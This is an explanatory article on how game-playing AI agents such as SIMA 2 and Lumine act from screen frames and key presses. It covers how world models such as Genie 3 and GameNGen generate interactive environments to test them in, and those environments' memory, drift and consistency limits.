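# Agents That See Frames and Press Keys in Worlds Generated by a Model: How the Set-up Works and What It Shows About the Agent

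## What is a generated environment?

A generated environment is a neural network that serves as an AI agent's surroundings. The network is a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next from earlier observations and actions, and the agent receives that prediction as its next observation. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent that receives images of a screen and returns key presses and mouse movements. Its developers connected it to Genie 3, a world model from the same company, and told it to go to a red mushroom. When the agent presses the key for "forward", Genie 3 generates the next view of a landscape that no one built, and the agent uses that image to choose its next key. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) gives the mushroom task as an example of what the agent could do in natural scenery after practising in generated city scenes.

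### The loop

The terms for this set-up come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. The *agent* is the system under test. Its *observation* at each step is one image of the screen, called a *frame*, and its *action* is what it does with the keys and mouse. A run from the first frame to the last is a *rollout*.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) presents a rollout as a few lines of code. The program resets the environment and gets a first observation. The agent chooses an action, the program passes it to the environment's "step" function, and the function returns a new observation. This repeats until the run ends. The program interacts with the environment only through "reset" and "step", so a researcher can put a game, a robot with a camera, or a neural network behind those two calls without changing the agent's code.

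Such an arrangement is a *closed loop* because each action changes the next observation, which shapes the next action. The term can also refer to a system that revises its own world model after its predictions fail. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes the two meanings. No such revision happens in the mushroom task, where Genie 3 stays the same however the agent behaves.

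The standard mathematical description is the partially observed Markov decision process. It has a hidden state $s$, which is everything about the environment that bears on what happens next, and it consists of three rules:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O(o_t \mid s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The sign $\sim$ means "is a random draw from". The transition rule $T$ turns the present state and the agent's action $a_t$ into the next state. The observation rule $O$ turns the state into what the agent receives, $o_t$. The *policy* $\pi$ is the agent itself, written as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the light of the history $h_t$: the instruction, all the frames so far and all the agent's own earlier actions. (For training, one adds a reward, a number that scores each step.)

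*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) defines these symbols for Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The state $s$ is the content of the program's memory, the observation $o$ is the pixels on the screen, the actions are key presses, and $T$ is the game's logic. The game is "partially observed" because $s$ includes things that are missing from $o$, such as a monster behind a closed door. The policy therefore needs the history as well as the latest frame. An agent that passed the mushroom and then turned round can find it again only if its memory retains some information from the earlier frames.

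### Three things that can lie behind the screen

Many times a second, a game engine updates its stored state according to the player's input, then renders that state as an image. People wrote the rules for both steps. A mushroom in a game has coordinates before the player first sees it and keeps them when the player looks away. A tester with access to the program can read those coordinates and check whether the agent reached the mushroom. Information that the program holds but the screen does not show is called *privileged state*, and SIMA 2 receives none of it. Below, *conventional simulators* means game engines and hand-written physics programs.

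When a camera films a real wood and a robot carries out the agent's commands, there is again a state, and a far richer one, but nobody wrote its rules or has a full listing of it. A tester has to measure where the mushroom is. Unlike any simulator, though, a real wood cannot have incorrect physics.

A world model in its simplest form has neither a stored state nor written rules. Po, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGen*, write it as a single line,

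$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(o \mid o_{t-L+1}, \dots, o_t, a_t),$$

where $L$ is the number of recent frames that the network takes as input and $\theta$ stands for its learned weights. They call the design "frames-as-state". The place of $s$ is taken by a strip of recent pictures, together with whatever text or image started the world off. Everything else has to come out of the weights, as a guess about what usually follows pictures like these.

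The guesses can be very good. GameNGen, the model that Valevski and colleagues trained to imitate Doom, has access to only 64 past frames, a little over three seconds of play, yet it keeps much of the game consistent for minutes. Some of the information it needs is always on the screen, such as the health and ammunition counts, which it can use to estimate whether the enemies in an area are already dead. But its estimates can break Doom's rules. Shooting and enemies appeared together in its training data, so when a player repeatedly shoots at nothing, GameNGen may produce an enemy, even though gunshots don't create enemies in Doom.

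The formula has two consequences. First, there may be no fact about where the mushroom is before it first comes into view. Each frame is a random draw, so pressing the same keys twice from the same start could lead to a mushroom behind different trees, or to none. Second, the agent may retain information about the world that the model no longer has. In a game, an old frame remains good evidence about the state, since the wall it showed is still in the game's memory. In a frames-as-state model, a frame that has dropped out of the window affects the future only through traces left in later frames. An agent that relies on its memory of the wall may then walk into a place that no longer has one, and it would be odd to count that as the agent's error.

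How serious this is depends on the model. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model's visual memory lasts up to about a minute. Po and colleagues gave their Doom model an explicit store outside the window, containing a map of the walls and the player's position, which places it somewhere between a game engine and a pure world model. They compared its frames with the real game's on a standard measure of pixel-level closeness, in decibels (higher is closer). The map brought no gain over the first 128 frames, where their model scored 20.06 and GameNGen scored 20.23. Over the next 128, their model scored 18.59 and GameNGen 17.33. This pattern would be expected if the problem is information lost from the window, though the gap is modest and both models get worse with time.

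### Why a recording will not do

An agent could also watch a film of someone walking through a wood, but the film's frames exist before the agent acts, so $a_t$ has no effect on $o_{t+1}$. If the agent presses "left" where the person in the film walked straight ahead, the film still continues straight ahead. A tester could check, frame by frame, whether the agent picks the key that the person in the film pressed. This measures imitation, but not what happens after a mistake, because the film doesn't show where the mistake would have led. An agent that agrees with the recording 95 times in 100 might correct every mistake at once, or might never recover from the first.

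Ordinary video generators fail for a related reason. Many of them generate all the frames of a clip together, which fixes the length in advance and leaves no point at which a key press could affect the video. Valevski and colleagues stress that interactive simulation is more than fast video generation, because the actions arrive only while the world is running. The model therefore has to generate one frame at a time from its own earlier output, which tends to be unstable.

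To test an agent, a generated environment must respond to the agent's actions. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this response in *Genie 2*, where several videos start from the same frame and then diverge because the human players pressed different keys. Chu and colleagues call this property intervention sensitivity, and they ask that a change of action alter the predicted future in a stable and sensible direction. Good pictures do not guarantee it, because a model can draw a coherent walk through a wood while ignoring the keys, and the agent then has no more influence over what happens than a viewer has over a film.

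### Where the idea came from

Learned models of an environment existed long before models that could draw one. SIMA Team traces them to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when programs used such models to plan, explore or learn without new experience. Those models helped the agent make decisions. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber also used one as the agent's surroundings, training an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a Doom scenario and then transferring it to the actual game. In 2024 GameNGen imitated Doom well enough for people to play it at 20 frames per second. These models copied existing worlds, whereas the Genie models make new ones, Genie 2 from a single image and Genie 3 from a text prompt in real time. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced their current successor in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. It starts from a text or an image and accepts further instructions while the world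 runs.

"World model" still covers both roles, the aid inside an agent and the environment outside it, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a visually coherent world model may provide an environment to act in without pursuing a goal itself. Genie 3, for example, receives the agent's actions and computes their results, whatever the goal. Only SIMA 2 receives the instruction about the mushroom.

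### Why anyone would test an agent there

One attraction of generated environments is that they supply unfamiliar places. To find out whether an agent has general abilities, a tester needs environments it wasn't trained on, and good commercial games are scarce and slow to make. Games also soon become familiar to the people who play them. For a fair human comparison with its agent, SIMA Team recruited people who had never played two of its test games, but they learned the mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. With a generated environment, a tester can create each new world by writing a sentence. SIMA Team adds that scenes generated during the test cannot be in the training data.

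That last argument is right about the scenes but weaker about their contents. SIMA 2 has Google's Gemini model at its core, and Gemini's training data very likely included woods and mushrooms. The test presents familiar things in a new arrangement and in a style unlike that of the video games in which the agent learned to use the keys.

The other attraction is that mistakes do no physical damage. A robot that learns by trial and error breaks things, wears out and needs someone to put the objects back. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a growing practice of replacing those physical trials with rollouts in a learned simulator, to train policies and to rank or check candidate behaviours. A game engine is just as safe, so the reason to prefer a neural network is that it combines safety with variety. SIMA Team notes that the world in a conventional simulator is only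 as complex as the physical realism and the other characters that its makers manage to put in.

However, the test environment may itself be wrong, which is a large difficulty. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists several limitations. Visual details and the permanence of objects can drift, more noticeably in longer simulations or as the user moves around the scene. Interactions among several independent agents remain hard to model. Continuous interaction lasts around a minute, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3. If the mushroom disappears while the agent is looking away, the rollout ends in failure, and the score doesn't show whether the agent or the environment was at fault.

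A model can also produce convincing images without simulating the game correctly. Valevski and colleagues showed people pairs of three-second clips, one from Doom and one from GameNGen after five to ten minutes of play. The raters identified the real game 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, though the researchers, who knew the model's weak points, could often tell within seconds. Yet when the player fires, the same model may generate a new enemy. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of how far world models can be called simulators, therefore emphasises closed-loop tests, which measure whether a model is useful for a task rather than only how its output looks. One benchmark it describes extracts a robot's actions from generated video and checks whether they work when carried out physically.

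For GameNGen, "wrong" has a clear meaning because Doom exists. One can feed the same key presses to the game and the model and measure how far the frames differ, and Valevski and colleagues define the aim of their simulation in this way. The landscape with the mushroom has no original, so one can judge it only against general expectations. Chu and colleagues name three that a model must meet to count as a simulator: it should stay coherent over a long run, respond properly to changed actions, and respect the laws of the domain it depicts. A world can meet any two of these and fail the third. Before blaming the agent for not reaching the mushroom, one has to establish that the mushroom was there for the whole run.

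## How does an agent act with only frames and keys?

Suppose a user tells SIMA 2 to go to the red mushroom, which is near the right edge of the screen. The agent has to turn roughly toward it, walk to it, and stop, using only the frames it sees.

### One decision

Each new frame is a 720p colour image. It joins a history of recent frames, the user's instructions and what the agent has written so far. The Gemini model at SIMA 2's core takes in this history and writes text. As SIMA Team describes it, that text can contain internal reasoning, a reply to the user and actions, and the agent chooses which of these to produce at each step. A program called the parser then uses fixed rules to convert any actions into presses of 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks, and mouse movements in discrete steps.

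Lumine, an agent that ByteDance trained in the role-playing game Genshin Impact, also writes its actions as text. *Lumine* (2025) gives an example of a complete action:

`92 0 0; Shift W; Shift W; Shift W; F W; F W; F`

The three numbers move the mouse 92 units to the right, without moving it vertically or turning the scroll wheel. The six groups after them list the keys held down during six successive slots of 33 milliseconds. A key stays down until it is missing from a group. Shift and W make the character dash forward, and F opens things. In a fifth of a second, the character turns towards a treasure chest, dashes to it and tries to open it.

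The format records how long a key stays down because many games treat a tap and a hold as different commands. Mouse movement is relative because the mouse turns the camera in most 3D games. An agent for office software can send the cursor straight to a chosen point on the screen, but SIMA 2 has to estimate how far to turn from how far off-centre the mushroom appears, then correct the estimate when the next frame arrives.

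Reasoning enters the decision as an extra step. If $r_t$ is the text that the agent writes to itself at step $t$, the policy splits into two factors:

$$\pi(r_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi(r_t \mid h_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t, r_t).$$

The agent writes some reasoning, which may be empty, and then produces an action that depends on it. When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that the red house down the street was the target, and then went there. Lumine writes such reasoning only at some steps, because writing it takes time.

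### How SIMA 2 learned to play

SIMA 2 began as Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model. The SIMA Team trained it in seven commercial games and three research environments, first by imitation and then by trial and error.

Most of the imitation data records human play as frames, the keys and mouse movements that went with them, and a description in words. SIMA Team collected it in two main ways. In one, a person played freely and afterwards described what they had been doing. These descriptions can misstate why the player acted, because a player who wandered past a campfire may later label that stretch "go to the campfire". The other way, the "Setter-Solver" method, avoids this by using two people. The Setter watches the game and gives live instructions, which the Solver carries out by controlling the character. Because the instruction comes before the action, the agent learns from cases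 in which an instruction led to key presses.

Recordings of human play don't include what the player was thinking, so SIMA Team selected a relatively small number of good examples and used Gemini Pro, a larger model, to write reasoning and dialogue consistent with what was on the screen and what the player did. They call this "bridge data". It also includes steps with no action, so that the agent learns to stand still once it has finished. Because a model wrote this reasoning afterwards to fit a human's actions, an agent trained on it learns to give plausible explanations. Those explanations may not govern its key presses, though the ripe tomato is one example that suggests they do.

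In the last stage, reinforcement learning, each task consists of a starting point in a game, an instruction and a function that checks the outcome. The agent receives a reward if it completes the task or correctly answers a question about the scene. Contractors explored from random points in the games and proposed many of these tasks, and SIMA Team removed those that a person could not complete within the time limit.

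How well an agent imitates people is a poor guide to how well it performs. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, measured how much probability SIMA 1, the predecessor of SIMA 2, gave to the actions humans had taken in recordings it hadn't seen. Beyond the most basic skills, this probability correlated at most weakly with the agent's performance. Practice with checkable outcomes trains the agent on performance itself, and the gains can be large. A survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, reports results for Gamer, a newer agent with a keyboard-and-mouse interface, on two side quests that its developers had kept out of training, in a game that was already familiar to it. Its success rates rose from 34.4 and 47.9 per cent after an early stage of training to 80.0 and 83.6 per cent after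 instruction training and reinforcement learning.

SIMA 1 had almost the same interface as SIMA 2, with images and an instruction as input and eight keyboard-and-mouse actions at a time as output. It learned by imitation, could not write text, and mostly handled tasks of under about ten seconds. Its developers also had to strengthen the influence of the instruction. They computed the policy with and without it and exaggerated the difference:

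$$\pi_{\text{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) + \lambda\,\bigl[\pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is the raw scores of the possible actions, before they are converted to probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The problem behind this formula affects any test of such an agent, because an agent could often guess the task from the scene alone, without using the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. A lone red mushroom in an empty clearing would be a weak test for the same reason. SIMA 2, with Gemini's language abilities, roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate across the training environments.

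### General reasoning without practice

SIMA Team also tested Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay, using the tasks that a program can score automatically. The team put considerable effort into prompts that would produce correctly formatted actions, but Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 per cent of the tasks and Pro on 7.0 per cent. SIMA Team concludes that models do not learn to act competently in a 3D world from pretraining on language and images, and need separate training for it. SIMA 2 is good evidence for this, because it started from Flash-Lite, the weaker of the two, and practice improved it far more than using a larger model would have.

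The untuned models may have scored low because they overlooked the target, misjudged their turns, or answered too late (some of SIMA Team's tasks allow as little as three seconds), and the scores don't show which. Luo and colleagues report a later comparison that isolates the effect of speed, between GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and an 8-billion-parameter policy from an early stage of Gamer's training. On four public game benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points and Gamer's policy about 34 when the game paused while each model computed. When the game kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 17.6 and Gamer's policy 29.5. So by 2026 a general model could beat a small specialist at choosing game actions if the game waited. SIMA Team's conclusion still looks right for real-time play, but it is too strong as a claim about control in general.

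The form of the actions matters too, even in NetHack, a turn-based dungeon game where slow answers carry no penalty. In a study that Luo and colleagues cite, agents without game training made nearly three times as much progress there with a library of ready-made skills in code as with basic actions. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game agents, applies the same idea to a Mario game. One model plays it with raw keys and mouse and again with named actions, so only the interface differs. A general model can accomplish a lot with named actions. Four agents based on Gemini 4 Argon completed Minecraft by defeating its dragon in about 27 hours, in a single run on the Easy setting. They wrote 2,783 programs that controlled the players through a software library, and never used a keyboard or mouse.

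Lumine's developers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other general models from 2025 in Genshin Impact. They gave the models ready-made commands, such as turning by a given angle or walking for a given time, and paused the game while the models computed. Even with this help, all five did worse on simple tasks than an early version of Lumine that received one frame at a time and had not yet had its main training in following instructions. Perception may be part of the explanation. Even in the later Lumine models that had this training, nearly half of the errors came from misreading the scene, for instance by overlooking a small object, while low-level control accounted for the smallest share.

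Training for control made the model worse at some other tasks. The finished SIMA 2 scored 8.4 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a coding benchmark, 15.4 per cent lower on competition mathematics and 19.5 per cent lower on hard science questions. SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, which is fair for coding but understates the drop in science.

### Why the environment can be swapped

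The Minecraft agents that worked through a software library could not act in a Genie 3 landscape, because their library exists only for Minecraft and a landscape made of frames has no list of objects to query. SIMA 2 can act in one unchanged, because it needs only images and a program that accepts keys and mouse movements, and Genie 3 provides both.

Abi Raad and colleagues gave the agent the same screen and controls as a person so that nobody would have to devise new inputs and outputs for each game, and so that recordings of people playing could serve directly as training data. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes another game agent, reduces control to moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys, and argues that such an agent can run unmodified in any standard computing environment.

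This argument establishes only that the agent can be connected, not that it will do well. Luo and colleagues describe a controlled study of 120 training configurations in which agents improved broadly early in training, even in worlds unlike those they had practised in, as they learned to use the interface. Later gains were confined to the training worlds and related ones, so skill with the controls seems to transfer more widely than knowledge of a particular world.

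NitroGen, an agent from NVIDIA and several universities, shows a similar pattern. It receives one frame of 256 by 256 pixels and no instruction, and it returns sixteen successive gamepad states. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained it on 40,000 hours of public videos in which players displayed their controller inputs on the screen. They left one game out of this training, gave the agent 30 hours of play from that game, and compared it with a fresh model that received only the 30 hours. In a 3D action role-playing game, the agent's success was 52 per cent higher than the fresh model's in combat and 25 per cent higher in navigation, but only 5 per cent higher in tasks specific to that game. Walking to a mushroom is the kind of skill that carries over, so it should be one of the easier tasks for an agent in a new world.

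The interface also relies on assumptions that can go unstated while every environment shares them, such as what each key does. A picture of a wood does not show that W means "forward", so the agent relies on a convention common to the games it has played. Where a game departs from that convention, text on the screen may help. In The Gunk, an adventure game outside its training, SIMA 2 used the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" to work out that it should hold down the left mouse button. A generated landscape may contain no such prompt. SIMA 2 can press 96 keys, but a world model responds usefully only to those its developers trained it to handle.

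The agent's control also depends on the camera. Abi Raad and colleagues chose only games that show the world through the character's eyes or from over its shoulder. An agent also needs to know roughly how far the view turns for each unit of mouse movement. Magne and colleagues list sensitivity settings and custom button mappings among the flaws in their training data, because they change what the same input does. If the view in a generated wood turned twice as far per unit as in the games SIMA 2 knows, the agent's first turn would overshoot the mushroom it was aiming for. It could correct the error from the next frame, but only if the mushroom were still in view.

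Screen layout also matters, because games label things. In regions it hadn't trained in, Lumine still found unfamiliar characters reliably, since the game shows each character's name overhead. It did worse with unfamiliar plants and minerals, which it had to recognise by their appearance or approach closely before a name came up. Without further training, Lumine also completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, neither of which it had played before. But Honkai: Star Rail comes from the developer of Genshin Impact, and all three are role-playing games with quest markers and dialogue menus, so a wood without labels or markers is in that respect a bigger change than a new game.

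### What the frames leave out

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. The agent has no sense of touch, so if a log blocks its path to the mushroom, the only sign is that the view stops changing while it holds down W. In a game this almost always means an obstacle, but in a generated environment it could also mean that the world model failed to respond to the key.

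The agent also isn't given exact positions, either its own or those of the things around it, so it has to judge distance from the image. Lumine sometimes jumped too early or too late because it misjudged how far away something was. A person playing from the same screen has no coordinates either, so the interface is a fair basis for comparing agents with human players. It is less realistic as preparation for controlling robots, which usually have sensors for the positions of their own joints.

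The tightest limit is memory. SIMA Team says that SIMA 2 has to work with a short history because a longer one would slow its responses. The agent Lumine keeps at most 20 frames, each taking up about 1,200 tokens, the units in which the model processes its input. At five frames a second, that is four seconds of vision. For anything older, Lumine relies on its most recent piece of written reasoning, and it clears the stored frames whenever it writes a new one. It can remember a mushroom it passed ten seconds ago only if that reasoning mentions it.

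Even four seconds of history help a good deal. The full Lumine agent completed 93 per cent of its runs on a mission of about an hour, which was split into five parts, each run three times. A version that received only the current frame completed 53 per cent. Some of that gain came from better handling of delays. But more history is not always better. On shorter tasks, an earlier version of the agent did best with ten frames and got worse with more, possibly because few of its training clips were as long as 20 frames. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from more than one past frame, but they had chosen tasks in which the opening picture already shows what to do. An agent that has to find its way back to something out of sight cannot do so from a single frame.

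Written notes can extend an agent's memory. SIMA Team paired SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro, which ran less often. Gemini Pro reviewed the recent video, issued the next instruction and wrote a summary for its own later use. In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) announced Google DeepMind research in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game with a persistent universe, where an agent would have to retain knowledge for far longer than present models can. It still presented SIMA 2 as the company's current agent of this kind and named no successor.

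In a generated environment, the agent may also forget an object that the environment still retains. Genie 3 can retain the mushroom for about a minute, but an agent with only four seconds of frames could lose track of it much sooner. If that agent turned away for twenty seconds and then searched in the wrong direction, the mushroom might still be where it had been.

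## How does a world model answer a key press?

When SIMA 2 holds down the W key, Genie 3 has to generate an image that looks like the last one seen from a step further forward, because it has no stored coordinates to update. At 24 images a second, it has about 42 milliseconds to generate each one.

### From key to picture

Google DeepMind has published an outline of how Genie 2 does this, and less about its successors. The frames-as-state formula needs two additions here, the earlier actions and a prompt:

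$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_t,\; c).$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, the text or image that describes the world. Earlier actions appear along with the latest one because some effects take time. For example, a character who jumped five frames ago still has to land, even if the agent has released the key.

Parker-Holder and colleagues used Genie 2 to make a scene with a forest path between two cabins, one with a red door and one with a blue door. Suppose the agent faces the blue door and presses W. The model has to process the current frame, but a 720p frame contains about 2.8 million numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and predicting them all directly would be slow. A network called an autoencoder therefore compresses each frame into a much smaller grid of numbers, its *latent* form, which a decoder can turn back into a good likeness of the frame.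 One widely used image autoencoder replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with four numbers, which would reduce the frame to 57,600 numbers.

The key press also becomes a short list of numbers, which joins the latent frames in a sequence. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, processes this sequence. During training, a causal mask blocks information about later frames, so the network learns to predict each frame only from what came before it, as it must during play.

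The new frame begins as random noise. Over a series of passes, the network removes part of the noise, guided by the earlier frames and the key, until a latent picture remains. This method is *diffusion*. To teach it, developers take a real next frame in latent form, $z_{t+1}$, add random noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$, and adjust the network until it can identify the noise. In a common version, training minimises

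$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\,\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t+1} + \sigma\epsilon,\; \sigma,\; z_{\le t},\; a_{\le t},\; c)\,\bigr\|^2,$$

the average squared error of the network's estimate $\epsilon_\theta$.

A diffusion model generates one of several possible futures, depending on the noise it starts from. If there might be a woodpile or a well behind the cabin, the model draws one or the other. A network that had to give a single best prediction would tend to produce a blurry average of the two.

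The decoder then turns the finished latent frame into pixels for the agent, and the model adds the latent frame to the history it uses to generate the next one. Generating each item in a sequence from the items before it is called *autoregression*. Language models produce text the same way.

Nothing so far forces the model to use the key press. A character who has run forward for ten frames usually keeps running, so a network could predict the eleventh frame quite well from the earlier frames alone. To make the key press matter more, Parker-Holder and colleagues used classifier-free guidance, the technique that strengthened the influence of the instruction in SIMA 1. In the world model, it exaggerates the difference that the key press makes to the network's estimate of the noise.

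Each pass also takes time. The videos of Genie 2 came from the full model. For real-time play, its developers used a "distilled" version, a network trained to approximate the full model with less computation. This version produced worse pictures.

### How a model learns what W does

Video shows what happened on the screen, but usually not which key the player pressed. The direct solution is to record both. Valevski and colleagues had a program play Doom and stored each of its actions with the matching frame, so their model, GameNGen, could learn what tends to follow each key. This works for a game that researchers can run as often as they like, but nearly all video on the internet comes without a record of the controls.

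Genie 1 showed that a model could do without one. As gen-ai.news noted in its report on the Genie 4 launch, the 2024 model learned from unlabelled video, with no record of actions and no game engine. It inferred *latent actions*, codes that stand for whatever the player seems to have done between one frame and the next. Two networks learn together:

$$\tilde a_t = E(o_1, \dots, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = D(o_1, \dots, o_t, \tilde a_t).$$

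The encoder $E$ receives the past frames and the next one, and picks a code $\tilde a_t$ from a short list. The second network, $D$, receives the past frames and the code, and reconstructs the next frame. Genie 1's list had eight codes, so each code carried at most three bits of information, far too little to encode a whole frame. The reconstruction is most accurate when those bits carry what $D$ can't infer from the past frames. In a video of a platform game, that is mostly whether the player moved left, moved right or jumped. After training, the developers stop using the encoder, and a person or an agent chooses the codes.

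The codes have no names, so someone has to try each one to learn what it does, for example that the fourth makes the character jump. The codes may also describe something other than the player's actions, such as a second character or a shaking camera, if that is the least predictable thing in the video. And eight codes are too few to cover SIMA 2's 96 keys, let alone fine mouse movements.

Genie 2 accepts keyboard and mouse actions. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained it on a large video dataset and did not say where its action labels came from. They do say it had to learn, for example, that an arrow key should move the robot in the picture and not the trees or clouds. In two of their outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player presses nothing, and a character in a snowboarding scene does parkour instead. The ghost is the bigger problem for a test, because pressing nothing is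 also an action, and a model has to learn what usually follows it. An agent told to wait by the blue door might have to deal with an event that neither it nor the tester caused.

### Fitting the agent's controls to the model's

Agents and world models come from different developers and rarely divide time in the same way, so a program called an *adapter* has to translate between them. Lumine's treasure-chest action, for example, lists the keys for six slots in a fifth of a second, while Genie 3 displays fewer than five frames in that time. Even if a model with that frame rate took one action per frame, as Genie 2 does, an adapter would have to fit six sets of keys into five.

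Other models take one action for a group of frames, often because their autoencoder merges several frames into one latent. With groups of four at 24 frames a second, each action covers 167 milliseconds. The first group would contain Lumine's whole dash and the start of its press on F. The adapter has to choose one of these actions or combine them into a set of keys that Lumine never pressed together. A quick tap may disappear or turn into a hold.

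Some models accept only a camera path, which is a list of positions and viewing directions. An adapter can turn W into a step forward and a mouse movement into a rotation, but F has no equivalent. Walls are also a problem. In a game, the engine stops the character at a wall even if the player keeps pressing W. A camera path specifies where the viewpoint will be, so if an adapter converts W into a metre of forward travel, the path continues even when something is in the way. At the cabin wall, the model must either depart from the path or draw a view from inside the timber.

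In the later Genie models, text controls some of what keys control in a game. A user can type that rain begins or that a deer appears, a feature that Parker-Holder and Fruchter call "promptable world events". They caution that the agent does not necessarily perform these events itself, and that the range of actions it can take directly is limited. Genie 4 follows the same division. In the recordings by Hadsell and colleagues, users move and look around with an ordinary keyboard and mouse, and steer events with text. If the blue door opens because somebody typed "the door opens", the agent hasn't opened it. Before setting the agent a task, a tester therefore needs to establish which results it can produce with its own keys.

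### A door out of sight

Suppose the agent looks at the blue door, turns away for twenty seconds, and turns back. At 24 frames a second, the model has generated 480 frames in the meantime. It can reproduce the door if it still has access to the frames from before the turn. GameNGen's 64 frames of history would be too few, but Genie 3's visual memory of about a minute, or some 1,440 frames, would be enough. In one Genie 3 demonstration, the trees beside a building stay the same as they pass in and out of view. Keeping such a long memory takes a lot of computation, because the history grows with every frame and the model has to use it many times a second.

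When the model can no longer use the frames that showed a place, it draws something plausible there instead. Oasis, a generated imitation of Minecraft from the companies Decart and Etched, showed this clearly in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground would look back to find an entirely new world, probably because a few seconds of plain blue sky show nothing of the place below. Genie 2 did better and could redraw parts of a scene that had left the view. Its developers checked whether the scene stayed consistent by telling a SIMA agent to turn around and to go behind the house.

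Drift is a different fault, and it can distort the door even while the agent is looking at it. Each generated frame contains small errors, and the model uses that frame to generate the next, so a smudge on the door handle affects how the handle looks in later frames. The model was trained on real frames but in play it works from its own, so its input looks less and less like its training data as play continues. If, for illustration, each frame had a one in a thousand chance of an error that the model never corrects, the chance of getting through a minute of 1,440 frames without one would be $0.999^{1440}$, or about 24 per cent. Valevski and colleagues added noise to the past frames when training GameNGen, so that it learned to repair flawed input as well as to continue from it.

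Reports about Genie 4 show that the problem persists. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected viewers' observations of Google's own demonstration videos. In one video, a castle tower changes from square to round within about eleven seconds. In another, a motorcyclist gains a helmet, although the prompt specified that he wore none. These are a few viewers' remarks about clips, so they don't show how often such changes happen, but anyone can look them up. The helmet suggests that even describing a detail in the prompt doesn't reliably keep it constant.

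Some facts don't appear in the frames. A locked door, for example, looks the same as an unlocked one. Popular AI uses this example to explain what a game engine adds, since the engine stores whether the door is locked until something changes it. In a model that relies on past frames, whether the door is locked may be undecided until the agent tries the handle. If the agent finds it locked, leaves and comes back later, the only record is the frames in which the door failed to open. Once those frames are gone, the door may well open, and an agent that had correctly concluded that it needed a key would appear to have been wasting its time.

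An explicit state avoids this. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast Genie 3 with NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, which store a scene's three-dimensional shape and appearance and compute each view from that store. The door stays in place because its position is stored. In Genie 3, consistency is "emergent", meaning that it arose from training and nobody programmed it. In return, its developers say, its worlds are far more dynamic. Google's *Project Genie*, the announcement of a public prototype based on Genie 3, makes the same point by comparing it with static 3D snapshots, which are consistent largely because nothing in them changes.

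Adding a store to a frame-based model gives some of both, as Po and colleagues did with their map of Doom's walls. But the store and the picture can disagree. 雷峰网's *拉爆游戏引擎*, a commentary on Genie 4 from a Chinese technology news site, gives a hypothetical example in which an event log records a door as closed while the model draws it open. The system has to work out whether something opened the door in the meantime, the log is out of date, or the picture has drifted. A tester can check the agent's result against the log, but only as long as the pictures agree with it, because the agent can act only on what it is shown.

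### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

The four Genie models improved in most respects, but not in all.

| Model | Announced | Worlds | Picture | Duration and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | early 2024 | 2D | about one frame a second | memory of 16 frames |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 3D, from one image | 360p; real time only when distilled | up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds in the examples |
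| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 3D, from text | 720p, 24 frames a second | a few minutes; visual memory of about one minute |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 3D with sound, from text or an image | 720p, real time | around a minute |

The durations are upper limits. Genie 2 could in theory run for 60 seconds but often broke down much earlier, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. The session length available to users may also differ from what the model can sustain. overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reports that Genie 3 sessions in the public prototype can now last three minutes, up from 60 seconds.

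The published figures for Genie 4 conflict. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, the day after the announcement, that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. Hadsell and colleagues give around a minute of continuous interaction. Testers should plan with the lower figure because it comes from the developer. On that figure, an agent's two-minute search would fit in Genie 3 but not in Genie 4.

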